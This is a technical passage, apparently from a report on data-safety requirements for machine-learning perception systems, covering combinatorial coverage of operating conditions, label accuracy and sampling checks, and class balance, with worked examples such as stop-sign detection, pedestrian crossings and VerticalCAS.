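These figures measure how accurately the tool labels images, not how complete the two datasets are. They are high, but rare conditions need more care because a few wrong labels can make a missing condition appear covered. With an error rate of 3.2 per cent, 50,000 images would have 1,600 wrong labels. If 50 of those labels named a variant that the dataset lacks, the count would suggest that the variant was covered. Errors also accumulate across features. If a tool labelled each of the six stop-sign features with 97 per cent accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would put about one image in six in the wrong cell ($1 - 0.97^6 \approx 0.17$). A person should probably check every image in the nearly empty cells.

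### Weaker criteria

Software testers have long had the same problem with too many combinations, and often settle for covering all combinations of a smaller number of factors, $t$. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) applies the idea to datasets, treating the class as one more factor. Coverage is the share of valid $t$-way combinations that appear in the data:

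$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{\text{valid } t\text{-way combinations present}}{\text{all valid } t\text{-way combinations}}$$

One stop-sign image has six feature values, so it covers 15 pairs of values at once. The number of images needed is therefore much smaller than the number of pairs. If every combination is valid, the six features give these totals:

| Criterion | Combinations to cover | Images needed |
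|---|---|---|
| Each value once | 21 | 4 |
| Each pair of values | 183 | at least 16 |
| Each set of three values | 847 | at least 64 |
| Each set of four values | 2,196 | at least 192 |
| All six values together | 1,728 | 1,728 |

Of the 183 pairs, 48 are between two four-level features, 108 are between a four-level and a three-level feature, and 27 are between two three-level features. Counting the 43 classes as a seventh factor brings the total to 1,086 pairs, which would take at least 172 images to cover. The developers of the stop-sign detector could easily collect enough images for pairwise coverage.

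In European aviation, *Coverage-Driven Verification* reports, the safety agency anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD parameters.

#### What each criterion assumes

Covering each value of each condition once is enough only if each failure is caused by one condition alone. For example, if thick fog makes the detector miss signs, the fog would have to do so whatever the rain or light.

Pairwise coverage relies on failures needing at most two conditions. For example, a program might crash only when an altitude is 0 and a volume is below 2.2. There is good evidence that most failures in ordinary software are of this kind. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes studies between 1999 and 2004 in which one or two parameters caused most bugs, and all or nearly all bugs involved no more than six. According to NIST, several studies found that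 covering all four-way to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing did.

This evidence probably does not carry over to neural networks. A crash like the one in the example comes from a branch in the code, and programmers rarely write branches that depend on many variables. A network has no such branches, and the effects of poor conditions may add up gradually. Suppose heavy rain, thick fog, darkness and severe damage each remove a fifth of the information the detector uses, and it needs half of that information to recognise a sign. Any two of these conditions leave 60 per cent, which is enough, but any three leave only 40 per cent. A set of 20 images might cover every pair, but it could contain at most 400 of the 847 three-way combinations.

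Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, study how well tests under one or two conditions predict performance under more. They note that a lane detector may cope with fog and with motion blur separately, yet fail when both are present. If conditions acted independently, the success rate under all of them would be the product of the separate rates. A model that gets 90, 80 and 70 per cent of images right under three separate conditions would get about 50 per cent right under all three ($0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$). The first step is to check this rule against the results for pairs of conditions.

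The crossing example allows a rough check of this kind. Gauerhof and colleagues measured miss rates of 8 per cent for fairly large, unobstructed pedestrians, 47 per cent for small, unobstructed ones, and 26 per cent for fairly large ones who were more than three-quarters hidden. If size and obstruction reduced the success rate by independent factors, the miss rate for small, mostly hidden pedestrians would be 57 per cent. The measured rate was 62 per cent, which is somewhat but not drastically worse. These figures are averages over several false-alarm rates, so they are not strictly probabilities.

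Where independence fails, Arif and colleagues train a second model on the results for single conditions and pairs, then use it to predict the results for larger combinations. On five image and language tasks, its aggregate error for three and four conditions was below 7 per cent, and it saved 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. This gives some support to the view that pairs carry most of the information. But a low aggregate error can hide a disastrous result for one combination, and an error of several percentage points is too large for verifying a requirement that permits a miss rate of 5 per cent. The method seems most useful for choosing which combinations to collect data on next.

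Risk-based selection chooses data according to judgements about danger. For the verification data, Hawkins's team adds images at the extremes of each range and images of combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. This uses a limited budget well if the experts can predict which conditions the model will handle poorly.

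Engineers may not be able to list all the operating conditions that matter to a network. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that people describe operating conditions in human terms, while a network processes arrays of numbers. Fog that makes driving harder for a person may not affect the network, which may fail on something no driver would notice. Their example is a picture of street art that a detector labelled as a bus. In their view, relying too heavily on a human list will create false confidence, and safety engineers should investigate the trained model to find out where it works. They admit they do not know how feasible this is.

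A sensible team would combine the criteria. It could require the data to cover every pair of values, every three-way combination of weather and light, and a list of dangerous combinations drawn from experts and from failures of trial models. Each requirement would then have its own justification.

### Dividing the operating conditions into parts

Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into partial operational domains (PODs), subsets that each describe a specific operating situation. In their lane-keeping example, a team might begin with a sunny highway, set the performance requirements there, and then change one attribute, such as sun to rain, to create the next POD. The team links each set of performance requirements to the PODs in which the model must meet it, and continues until the PODs together cover everything in the ODD that affects the model.

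Teams can leave out attributes that do not matter if they record the omission. If they later discover that another attribute affects the model, they must update the PODs and the robustness requirements. This gives teams a reason to stop adding attributes and gives assessors a list of exclusions to question.

Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that ambient temperature may be one attribute to exclude. However, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, which has several of the same authors, includes extreme temperature in a table of factors that can degrade a camera's images. Temperature may matter for the camera even if it is irrelevant to the lane markings being filmed.

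The method for merging PODs also has a problem. Each POD is a tree of attributes, and merging two trees lists their values side by side, so that "sun" and "rain" both appear under "weather". Suppose a team has covered straight roads in sun, straight roads in rain, and curved roads in sun. The merged tree contains sun, rain, straight and curved, so it appears to cover the whole ODD even though the team has not covered curved roads in rain. The table that counts each feature separately has the same weakness, so a team should also keep the list of original PODs.

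Situation coverage is a way to enumerate the parts systematically. Engineers choose the factors that matter, give each a few discrete states, and make a grid whose rows are the possible combinations. *Robustness Requirement Coverage* applies this to camera degradation, which is the subject of Gauerhof and colleagues' requirement on system failures. It starts from an earlier list of thirty factors and sorts the relevant ones into five types:

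| Type of factor | Example | Rows in grid |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between manufactured cameras | misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | low light | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each row becomes a POD that the team attaches to a performance requirement. The total of 252 rows is manageable only because the paper does not combine factors of different types. Fully combining the five grids would produce about 80.6 million rows. The separate grids do not cover a scratched lens in low light, although this could occur in any old car driven at dusk.

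The paper excludes factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because they do not change the images themselves. This is reasonable for a detector that judges each image separately, but the crossing detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five, and dropped frames use up part of that allowance. The paper is a position paper with illustrative expert judgements and no experiment, so it offers no evidence yet that the grids help to find failures.

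### A coverage test for collision avoidance

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, apply the strictest criterion to an aviation system. They want at least one data point in every remaining combination after removing those that cannot occur or do not matter. The method has five steps:

1. Group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
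2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, either from physics or from data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical, and keep any doubtful ones.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Find the combinations of bins that contain no data, create scenarios for them, and repeat.

If the dependencies come from data, engineers may also remove very unlikely combinations, but only if the certification authority accepts this.

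The case study is VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The test data are 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
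| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The original bins give 55,296,000 combinations. Reducing two of the variables to a single bin each brings this down to 192,000.

Two physical rules then remove more. If the intruder flies level, the aircraft can close a vertical gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. Stefani and colleagues count a vertical separation below 100 feet as a near miss. With $\tau$ seconds left, a near miss is therefore possible only if the altitude difference is at most

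$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}.$$

Ten seconds before the closest approach, for example, differences above 633 feet can be ignored. The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations.

The 1.97 million rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 per cent. The two rules removed 69 per cent of those covered combinations. After the rules, the rows covered 2,001 of 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. These low figures are no criticism of the method, because the earlier simulations were not designed for coverage. But they show that a large dataset can be far from complete, since there were on average about 305 rows for each covered combination.

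The method's main output is a list of the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations. Simulating a combination such as a damaged stop sign in thick fog is far easier than finding one in the real world.

Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but this is true only in a narrow sense. By far the largest reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, comes from using one bin each for the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advice. They justify the single bin for vertical speed by noting that the intruder always flies level in their scenarios. But the stated ODD includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. With only one bin for vertical speed, a dataset could reach 100 per cent coverage without containing any of these intruders.

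Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet above the intruder and climbing. The encounter is harmless unless the network outputs an instruction to descend. Testers can't find out whether it ever does so without data from the encounters that the rule removes.

Stefani and colleagues state that covering a combination shows only that someone tested it, not that the network behaved correctly there. The method also cannot yet handle categories with no natural order, such as the 43 classes of road sign. The case study has only five variables, so they have not yet demonstrated the grouping step, or the method on a much larger ODD.

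### Conditions nobody listed

All these criteria start from a list of conditions. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) sets out a method for arguing that an AI system is free of known types of weakness. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to assert that the identified robustness conditions are complete.

The stop-sign list, for instance, omits snow on the sign, dirt on the lens and motion blur. Suppose a dataset fills all 1,728 cells, and the team then realises that a wet lens matters. Adding wet and dry lens states doubles the number of cells to 3,456. If every image was taken with a dry lens, the same dataset's coverage falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

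Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fall within the ODD according to its listed parameters but would fall outside it if the list included a missing parameter. Engineers can also make the opposite mistake, treating a data point as outside the ODD only because their description lacks a parameter.

A team can look for missing conditions by examining the model's errors. If the detector finds most signs in a cell but consistently misses a few, the missed images probably differ from the others in some way that the list does not capture. The team cannot see this with only one image per cell, which is another reason to require several from different places. This method will not find a condition that is absent from the whole dataset, so the team also needs reports from similar systems and from road trials.

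### Continuous variables and bins

Rain, distance and light vary continuously, so no dataset can contain every value. Engineers have to divide them into bins, and the measured coverage depends heavily on the bins they choose. With one bin per variable, any dataset has complete coverage. If Stefani and colleagues had used altitude bins of 300 feet instead of 30, there would have been 19,200 combinations before the physical rules were applied, and the same data might have covered up to 34 per cent of combinations instead of 3.36 per cent.

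The width of each bin should therefore depend on how much a change in the condition affects the model. The SMIRK requirement, for example, covers distances of 10 to 100 metres. A person's height in the image halves between 10 and 20 metres but shrinks by only a tenth between 90 and 100, so bins 10 metres wide would be too coarse nearby and needlessly fine far away. Bins of 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and 80 to 100 metres would make more sense.

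Even then, a single image of a person at 41 metres would count as covering the bin from 40 to 80 metres. The requirement could specify images near both ends of each bin. Stefani and colleagues chose altitude bins slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320, which gives the bin size some physical basis. A stronger justification would be a test showing that the model's error rate hardly changes within a bin.

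The stop-sign list gives 10 and 50 per cent as levels for how much of a sign is hidden but does not define bins, so a labeller cannot tell where a sign that is 30 per cent hidden belongs.

### Operating conditions inferred from the data

Since experts struggle to list all the conditions, engineers could try to infer them from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to do this. They give each recorded state a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 further away. They then combine the functions:

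$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

A new state $x$ belongs to the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold. In effect, the ODD is the region close enough to the recorded data. If engineers also have examples that should be outside the ODD, the method narrows nearby functions until the ODD excludes those examples.

An operational design domain (ODD) inferred from data can follow complicated shapes that a list of ranges would miss. In a test on VerticalCAS data, Christensen and colleagues removed one region and checked whether the inferred ODD wrongly included it. A simple outer boundary around the remaining data included 55 per cent of the points in the removed region, while their method included 4 per cent.

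They also compared inferred ODDs with known ones for vertical and horizontal collision avoidance, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. More than 99 per cent of the test states that the method accepted were in the known ODD. But at the threshold they calibrated, it accepted only 59 per cent of the test states in the known vertical ODD and 46 per cent of those in the horizontal one. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of either ODD. Half of the test states were small variations on recorded ones, so the method probably recovered an even smaller share of the whole ODD.

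A completeness claim is circular if the ODD is defined from the dataset, because the data will then cover the ODD whatever they contain. In Stefani and colleagues' study, the simulated flights covered 3.36 per cent of the combinations in the expert-defined grid. If the team had instead drawn the ODD around those flights, the same flights would have covered nearly all of it.

Christensen and colleagues intend their method of inferring the operational design domain (ODD) from data to support expert judgement and to provide one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. They warn that the inferred ODD includes unsafe conditions if someone recorded them, and omits valid conditions if nobody did. A team could compare the inferred ODD with the experts' version and investigate every difference. An area that only the experts include needs more data, and one that appears only in the data may reveal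 a condition the experts forgot.

An inferred ODD can also be a real restriction if the system operates only within it. Suppose the cart's developers recorded only by day and inferred the ODD from those recordings. If the cart stops at dusk, the dataset covers the conditions in which the detector operates, but the factory cannot use the cart on the night shift. If the cart keeps driving, the detector is working in conditions that the dataset does not cover, even though the dataset appears complete when judged against the inferred ODD.

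## Accuracy of labels and measurements

Data are accurate if their labels and measurements match what they describe to within stated limits. Paterson and colleagues expect an accuracy requirement to set those limits on variation in how people gather, process and label the data. The University of York's online guidance also covers sensor errors.

Model accuracy, unlike label accuracy, is the share of a model's answers that agree with the labels. Suppose the people labelling the factory cart's images skip anyone who is sitting down. A detector that misses everyone sitting down could then get a perfect score, while a better detector that found them would score lower because those detections would count as false alarms.

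### Why labels matter twice

The model learns from one set of labels, and testers judge it against another. If both sets contain the same mistake, the test will not reveal it.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, show how much a score can depend on the labels. They paid annotators to label four widely used image datasets again, including KITTI, which contains street scenes recorded from a car. They then scored six detectors against both the old and the new labels. Three of the results for KITTI, as mean average precision out of 100, were:

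| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels | Score on original labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | no | 29.2 | 39.4 |

The original labels leave out many small or partly hidden objects, and the first two detectors had apparently learned to leave them out too. Grounding DINO's score probably rose because some of the detections counted as false alarms were real objects. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the ranking stays largely stable, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first, so a team choosing by this score would have picked a different detector.

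Mistakes explain only part of the change, because KITTI's original labellers marked some regions "don't care" and labelled nothing in them, while the new labels cover the whole image. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, scores fell by about five points or less.

### Three requirements for the crossing

For the car that must stop at a crossing, Gauerhof and colleagues write three accuracy requirements:

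- Each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian.
- No box is more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.
- Every pedestrian in the data has a correct label.

The requirement that labels include the whole pedestrian comes from the rule that the detector must place people within 50 centimetres of their true position. Testers measure the detector's error against the label, so any error in the label can add to it. If a labelled box cuts off an arm that reaches 40 centimetres towards the car's path, a detector that passes the test could still be 90 centimetres short of the person's hand.

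Labellers could satisfy that requirement by drawing a much too large box around each person, and a car trained on such labels would treat empty road as occupied. Gauerhof and colleagues add the upper limit to prevent this, but they do not explain why they set it at 10 per cent.

The requirement to label every pedestrian comes from the limit on missed frames, which allows the detector to miss a person in at most one frame in five. A network trained on images with unlabelled pedestrians learns to miss similar people, and testers cannot count a miss where there is no label. If 10 per cent of pedestrians have no label, and the detector misses all of them and 15 per cent of the others, testers will record a miss rate of 15 per cent. The true rate is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 23.5$ per cent, which is above the limit of 20 per cent.

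This requirement could also go under completeness. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Johansson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes and sorted 18 recurring labelling problems under completeness, accuracy and consistency. They put missing objects under completeness. Accuracy seems the better heading, because collecting more images would not add the missing box around an unlabelled person.

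### The 10 per cent tolerance

As with the stop signs, the size of the box matters most if the car has a single camera and judges distance from apparent size. If the camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, a person of height $H$ who appears $h$ pixels tall is at a distance of

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

If the box is 10 per cent too tall, a pedestrian at 50 metres seems to be at $50/1.1 \approx 45.5$ metres. That is about 4.5 metres too near, nine times the allowed error of 50 centimetres. To stay within that limit, the box's height would have to be correct to about 1 per cent.

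The example's camera produces images 1,280 pixels wide. If its horizontal field of view is 50 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 47 pixels tall at 50 metres. One per cent of that is about half a pixel, and nobody can label that precisely. Even perfect bounding boxes would not be enough, because people differ in height. If someone at that distance is 10 per cent shorter than the software assumes, it will place them 5.6 metres too far away.

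The requirements also allow a box to be too large but never too small. If the labelled heights are spread evenly between exact and 10 per cent too tall, the network will probably learn to draw boxes about 5 per cent too tall. It would then place people who are 50 metres away about 2.4 metres too near, however many images it learned from.

The tolerance for sideways position is stricter than it needs to be. Ten per cent of the width of a person 50 centimetres wide is 5 centimetres, only a tenth of the allowed error. That is 1.4 pixels in the image, which is hard to achieve when drawing boxes by hand.

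The car in the example has a stereo camera, which measures depth from the shift between two images taken side by side, so the box only has to show which part of the image belongs to the person. A little extra background at the top need not change the measured distance, so 10 per cent may be acceptable. This depends on the architecture, so the requirement should name the assumed method of measuring distance.

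Measurement accuracy matters more with a stereo camera. If its lenses are 12 centimetres apart, the position of a person 50 metres away differs by about 3.3 pixels between the two images, and an error of a tenth of a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 1.5 metres. Testers therefore need a more accurate instrument, such as a laser scanner, to measure where people really were. They also have to match its readings to the right images. At 60 km/h the car moves 56 centimetres between frames, so pairing an image with a scan taken one frame later introduces an error larger than the 50-centimetre allowance.

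Saeeda and colleagues list poorly synchronised sensors as a recurring problem. The crossing example's three accuracy requirements don't cover this problem because they all concern boxes and labels. A fourth could require the recorded distance to each pedestrian to be within, say, 10 centimetres of the true distance when the camera took the image.

### Labelling what nobody can see

In the stop-sign example, each box must contain the entire sign, even when something hides part of it, so annotators have to guess where the hidden edges are.

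Guessing the size of the hidden part of a sign is often easy. A stop sign is a regular octagon, so if a hedge hides the lower half of a stop sign facing the camera, the annotator can make the box as tall as it is wide. The guess is harder if a branch hides one side of a sign angled away from the camera, because the angle makes the sign look narrower by an unknown amount. The rule also sets no upper limit on box size, so an unsure annotator can comply by drawing a box that is far too big.

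The guess can be much worse for pedestrians. If only a head and shoulders show above a parked car, the annotator has to guess where the feet are. The crossing requirements allow a box at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest correct one, but nobody knows the size of the smallest correct box in this case.

Labelling only what is visible would avoid guessing, but it can make labels inconsistent. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the car industry writes labelling rules, quotes a researcher who warns that annotators may interpret "visible parts" differently. For example, one annotator might draw a single box around a person standing behind a lamp post, and another might draw a box on each side of the post.

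Mixing the two rules is worse than using either one consistently. If the right half of a sign is hidden, a box around the visible half has an intersection over union of 0.5 with a box around the whole sign. A detector that boxes the visible half exactly would score 1 against the label of an annotator who boxed the visible half, and 0.5 against the label of an annotator who boxed the whole sign.

A better requirement might specify two boxes, one around the visible part of an object and one around its estimated whole, with each estimated edge marked. Testers could then apply a strict tolerance to the edges annotators could see and a looser one to the estimated edges.

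### Checking accuracy by sampling

To check the stop-sign labels, Hawkins relies on trained labellers and random sampling, but gives neither a sample size nor an acceptable number of errors. Without them, the check could prove almost anything or almost nothing. (For the crossing example's public dataset, Gauerhof and colleagues found no information on how anyone had checked the boxes.)

The calculation for test images with no misses also works for labels. Because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$, a team that draws 299 labels at random and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If it finds one error, it needs a sample of 473 to reach the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995 labels with no errors.

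A sample cannot show that a dataset contains no errors. If a dataset has 52,000 labels, finding no errors in a sample of 299 is compatible with about 500 wrong labels in the whole set. Checking every label would not prove that there are no errors either, because checkers also make mistakes. When Penquitt and colleagues had KITTI labelled again, three annotators in turn searched each image for each class of object. Experts then reviewed 600 images and found that 11.6 per cent of visible objects were still unlabelled, compared with 41.5 per cent in the original dataset.

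The crossing requirement that every pedestrian be correctly labelled is therefore impossible to verify by sampling. A team could replace it with a limit derived from the permitted miss rate. Let $u$ be the share of pedestrians without a label, and assume the worst, that the detector misses all of them. If testers measure a miss rate of 15 per cent on the others, the true rate stays within 20 per cent as long as

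$$u + (1-u) \times 0.15 \le 0.20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \le 0.059$$

This treats the limit of one frame in five as an average and leaves out the harm that missing labels do in training. But it gives the team a number to check and a reason for it.

To check how many people are unlabelled, the team has to sample whole images and search each one for people. A random sample of labels would not work, because it cannot include the missing ones. The team should also sample difficult conditions separately, because the overall figure can be good even when the figure for night images is bad.

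Checkers should preferably label the sample without seeing the existing labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that, for kitchen objects in COCO, annotators chose a class about 17 percentage points more often when it was proposed to them. They found no such effect in KITTI, so the risk depends on how hard the objects are to tell apart.

### When annotators disagree

Sampling works only if the checker can tell whether a label is right. Saeeda and colleagues report that people in the industry are unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One quality expert told them that unambiguous labelling requirements are impossible because images are "inherently ambiguous".

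The team can define whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. The safety requirement suggests that they should, since the car must stop for anyone on the crossing, whatever their job. But if the image shows only a dark smudge 20 pixels tall, a definition won't help the team tell whether it is a person or a post.

Teams often measure how well annotators agree, for instance with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. High agreement shows that annotators apply the labelling rules consistently, but they could all be wrong in the same way. Low agreement may mean that the rules are bad, or that the image does not show enough to determine the label.

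Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how much such cases affect an estimate of label error. They took 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original pedestrian labels and had annotators search them again for people. At least 11 annotators then judged whether each box contained a real person, and as many judged what that person was doing. From the answers, Penquitt and colleagues calculated a probability that the box showed a pedestrian. The number of errors in the original labels depended heavily on which boxes they counted:

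| Boxes counted as pedestrians | No original label | Badly placed original label |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, probability at least 0.5, anywhere in the image | 683 | 179 |
| At least 25 pixels tall, probability at least 0.5, outside "don't care" regions | 228 | 156 |
| At least 40 pixels tall, probability at least 0.8, outside "don't care" regions | 42 | 87 |

Penquitt and colleagues summarise this by saying that at least 18 per cent of labels are missing or inaccurate. But that figure uses the 25-pixel limit with a probability of 0.8, and the same formula gives about 13 per cent for the last row of the table.

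If all 896 original labels are right, about 43 per cent of pedestrians have no label under the loosest definition of a pedestrian, 20 per cent under the middle one and 4 per cent under the strictest. The same dataset could therefore fail or meet the 5.9 per cent limit derived above, depending on the definition. To be testable, an accuracy requirement has to state the minimum size and minimum level of agreement for counting someone as a pedestrian.

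Agreement is hard to measure precisely with few annotators. If 7 out of 11 people see a pedestrian, the share of all annotators who would see one could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 85 per cent. A team could sensibly exclude such cases from the error count but record them separately, so that testers can see how the detector handles them.

The minimum size should come from the distance at which the car must detect people. With the 50-degree camera assumed earlier, an adult at 50 metres is about 47 pixels tall, but a child 1 metre tall is only 27. A 40-pixel limit would make the labels look much better, partly by leaving out small children at the distance where the car has to decide whether to stop.

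## Balance between classes and conditions

Balance requirements govern the proportions of different kinds of examples in a dataset. They can apply to classes, such as types of road sign, or to features, such as the weather or the age of pedestrians. A dataset with correct labels that covers every condition can still be unbalanced, because it may contain thousands of examples of one kind and only a handful of another.

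The sources set different targets for balance. Hawkins and colleagues call a dataset balanced by class if every class has the same number of samples. Paterson and colleagues call equal numbers the ideal but want the requirements to ensure a sufficient number in each class. Imrie and colleagues ask whether the distribution is appropriate. A dataset can meet one of these targets and miss another. Ten images of each road sign would be equal but surely too few, while 2,000 images of one sign and 40,000 of another might be enough despite the imbalance.

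### Balance without completeness

Because an assessor judges balance from inside the dataset but completeness against the operating domain, a dataset can have either one without the other. Suppose the factory cart works by day and at night, and its developers could use any of three datasets of 10,000 images:

| Dataset | Person, day | Person, night | No person, day | No person, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
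| A | 150 | 50 | 6,800 | 3,000 |
| B | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| C | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

Dataset A is complete for these conditions but badly unbalanced, since only 2 per cent of its images show a person. Dataset B has equal numbers of images in each class but no night images. An assessor who did not know that the cart works at night would find nothing wrong with the dataset. Dataset C has equal numbers of both classes and of day and night images, but a network could classify every image correctly by reporting a person whenever the picture is bright.

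A reviewer can judge balance from the dataset alone only if balance means equal numbers. Whether 50 images of people at night are "sufficient" or "appropriate" depends on the permitted miss rate and on how hard people are to see.

A dataset with balanced classes can still have unbalanced features. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. They argue that the developers should have required gender balance in the data, because hospitals would use the model for women too. Such an imbalance is easy to find, but *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* lists both understanding its effect on a model and correcting for it as open problems.

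The emergency-braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* has requirements for balance in gender and age. The data must represent each relevant class and feature in a way that "ensures AI fairness". The simulator had eight human figures (three women, four men and one boy), and the developers ran 616 scenarios with each. Each figure therefore appears equally often, but women appear in 37.5 per cent of the scenarios and girls in none. Because the requirements don't specify proportions, an assessor could call this fair or unfair without contradicting them.

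The SMIRK developers link these two requirements to their general requirements on missed pedestrians and false alarms, but not to any performance or robustness requirement. This seems an oversight, because one robustness requirement is to recognise pedestrians of any size, and children are smaller than adults. The developers added a further balance requirement, that the data contain both positive and negative examples, mainly to match the crossing example of Gauerhof and colleagues and to prevent questions from assessors.

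### Equal numbers of every road sign

The stop-sign example requires the same number of samples for every sign in the Highway Code (Hawkins refers instead to the UK's 2016 traffic sign regulations). Equal sampling does not clearly follow from any safety requirement. All three requirements allocated to the detector and the required mean average precision of 0.90 concern stop signs, so a detector could meet them all without being able to read a speed limit sign.

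The developers need images of other signs so that the detector learns not to mistake them for stop signs. But images of a no-entry sign, which is also red and white, are more useful for this than those of a blue cycle-route sign, so collecting equal numbers of each would be a poor use of effort.

The example starts from a broader requirement, that the car obey all traffic signs, and this is the best candidate for justifying balanced classes. If developers calculated mean average precision over every type of sign, each type would count equally in the score, and equal numbers of samples would be a natural starting point. However, Paterson and colleagues point out that the safety requirements vary with the response each sign calls for, which is a reason to treat signs differently.

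The requirement also sets no minimum number of samples per sign, so a dataset with one image of each sign would satisfy it. The actual dataset cannot satisfy it, because the UK regulations define far more signs than the dataset's 43 German classes, and most British signs have no samples.

### Merging some classes and thinning others

The developers found too few caution signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so they merged these signs into one class. They had more speed-restriction signs than they needed, so they discarded some. Hawkins presents both steps as ways of meeting the requirement.

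Merging classes does not meet the requirement as written, because the requirement applies to each type of sign, and a dataset with 100 images of a cattle sign still has 100 after the merger. The merger changes the task, since the detector no longer has to distinguish cattle from deer. This may be safe if the car slows to the same speed for every animal sign, but the developers should then define an "animal warning" class in the ML safety requirements, and give that reason, before anyone counts images. If the car should check the hedges for deer but be ready for cattle standing in the road, the merger removes information it needs.

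Merging can also hide the original shortage. Suppose the merged class has 1,200 images, of which 1,080 show deer signs, 100 show cattle signs and 20 show toad signs. A detector that recognises only the deer signs will find 90 per cent of the class. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* calls small, isolated groups of inputs like the toad signs "small disjuncts", and lists finding them as an open problem.

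Hawkins's account of the speed signs is ambiguous. It treats them as one class, but a detector with a single class for all speed limits could not tell 30 mph from 60 mph. Paterson and colleagues give this confusion as an example of unsafe behaviour. If each limit has its own class, each needs its own count of examples.

Thinning a class at random also removes images of rare conditions at the same rate as images of common ones. If 8,000 images of speed signs include 40 taken at night in heavy rain, keeping a random 1,200 would leave about six of the 40. The developers would do better to discard near-duplicates taken in ordinary conditions.

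### What equal numbers do to a model's scores

Classes are rarely equally common in service. A classifier's score for a class depends on both the image and how common the class was in training (its prior probability). *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) warns that decisions based on these scores may be suboptimal if the priors in service differ from those in training.

Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of images with and without a stop sign, but only one image in a thousand contains a stop sign in service. The classifier gives an image a score of 0.9 for "stop sign". The correction in *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (2023) is to multiply the score for each class by the ratio of its new prior to its old one. Dividing by the total then makes the results add up to 1:

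$$P(\text{sign}) = \frac{0.9 \times \frac{0.001}{0.5}}{0.9 \times \frac{0.001}{0.5} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.999}{0.5}} = \frac{0.0018}{0.2016} \approx 0.009$$

Suppose that 9 per cent of images with a stop sign look like this one, as do 1 per cent of images without. In the balanced training data, nine out of ten such images contain a sign, which gives the score of 0.9. Among 100,000 images from service, only 100 contain a sign. Of these, 9 look like this one, as do 999 of the 99,900 images without a sign. The probability that such an image from service contains a stop sign is therefore 9 in 1,008, or about 0.9 per cent.

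This situation is called prior shift, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) defines as a change in class frequencies while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. If the developers balanced the classes by adding synthetic stop signs that look unlike real ones, the distribution within that class changes and the correction may be wrong.

For an object detector, even the training prior is unclear. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* notes that every part of an image outside the labelled boxes is a negative example. Including equal numbers of each sign fixes the proportions among the signs, but background examples still vastly outnumber all of them.

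#### Reweighting and thresholds

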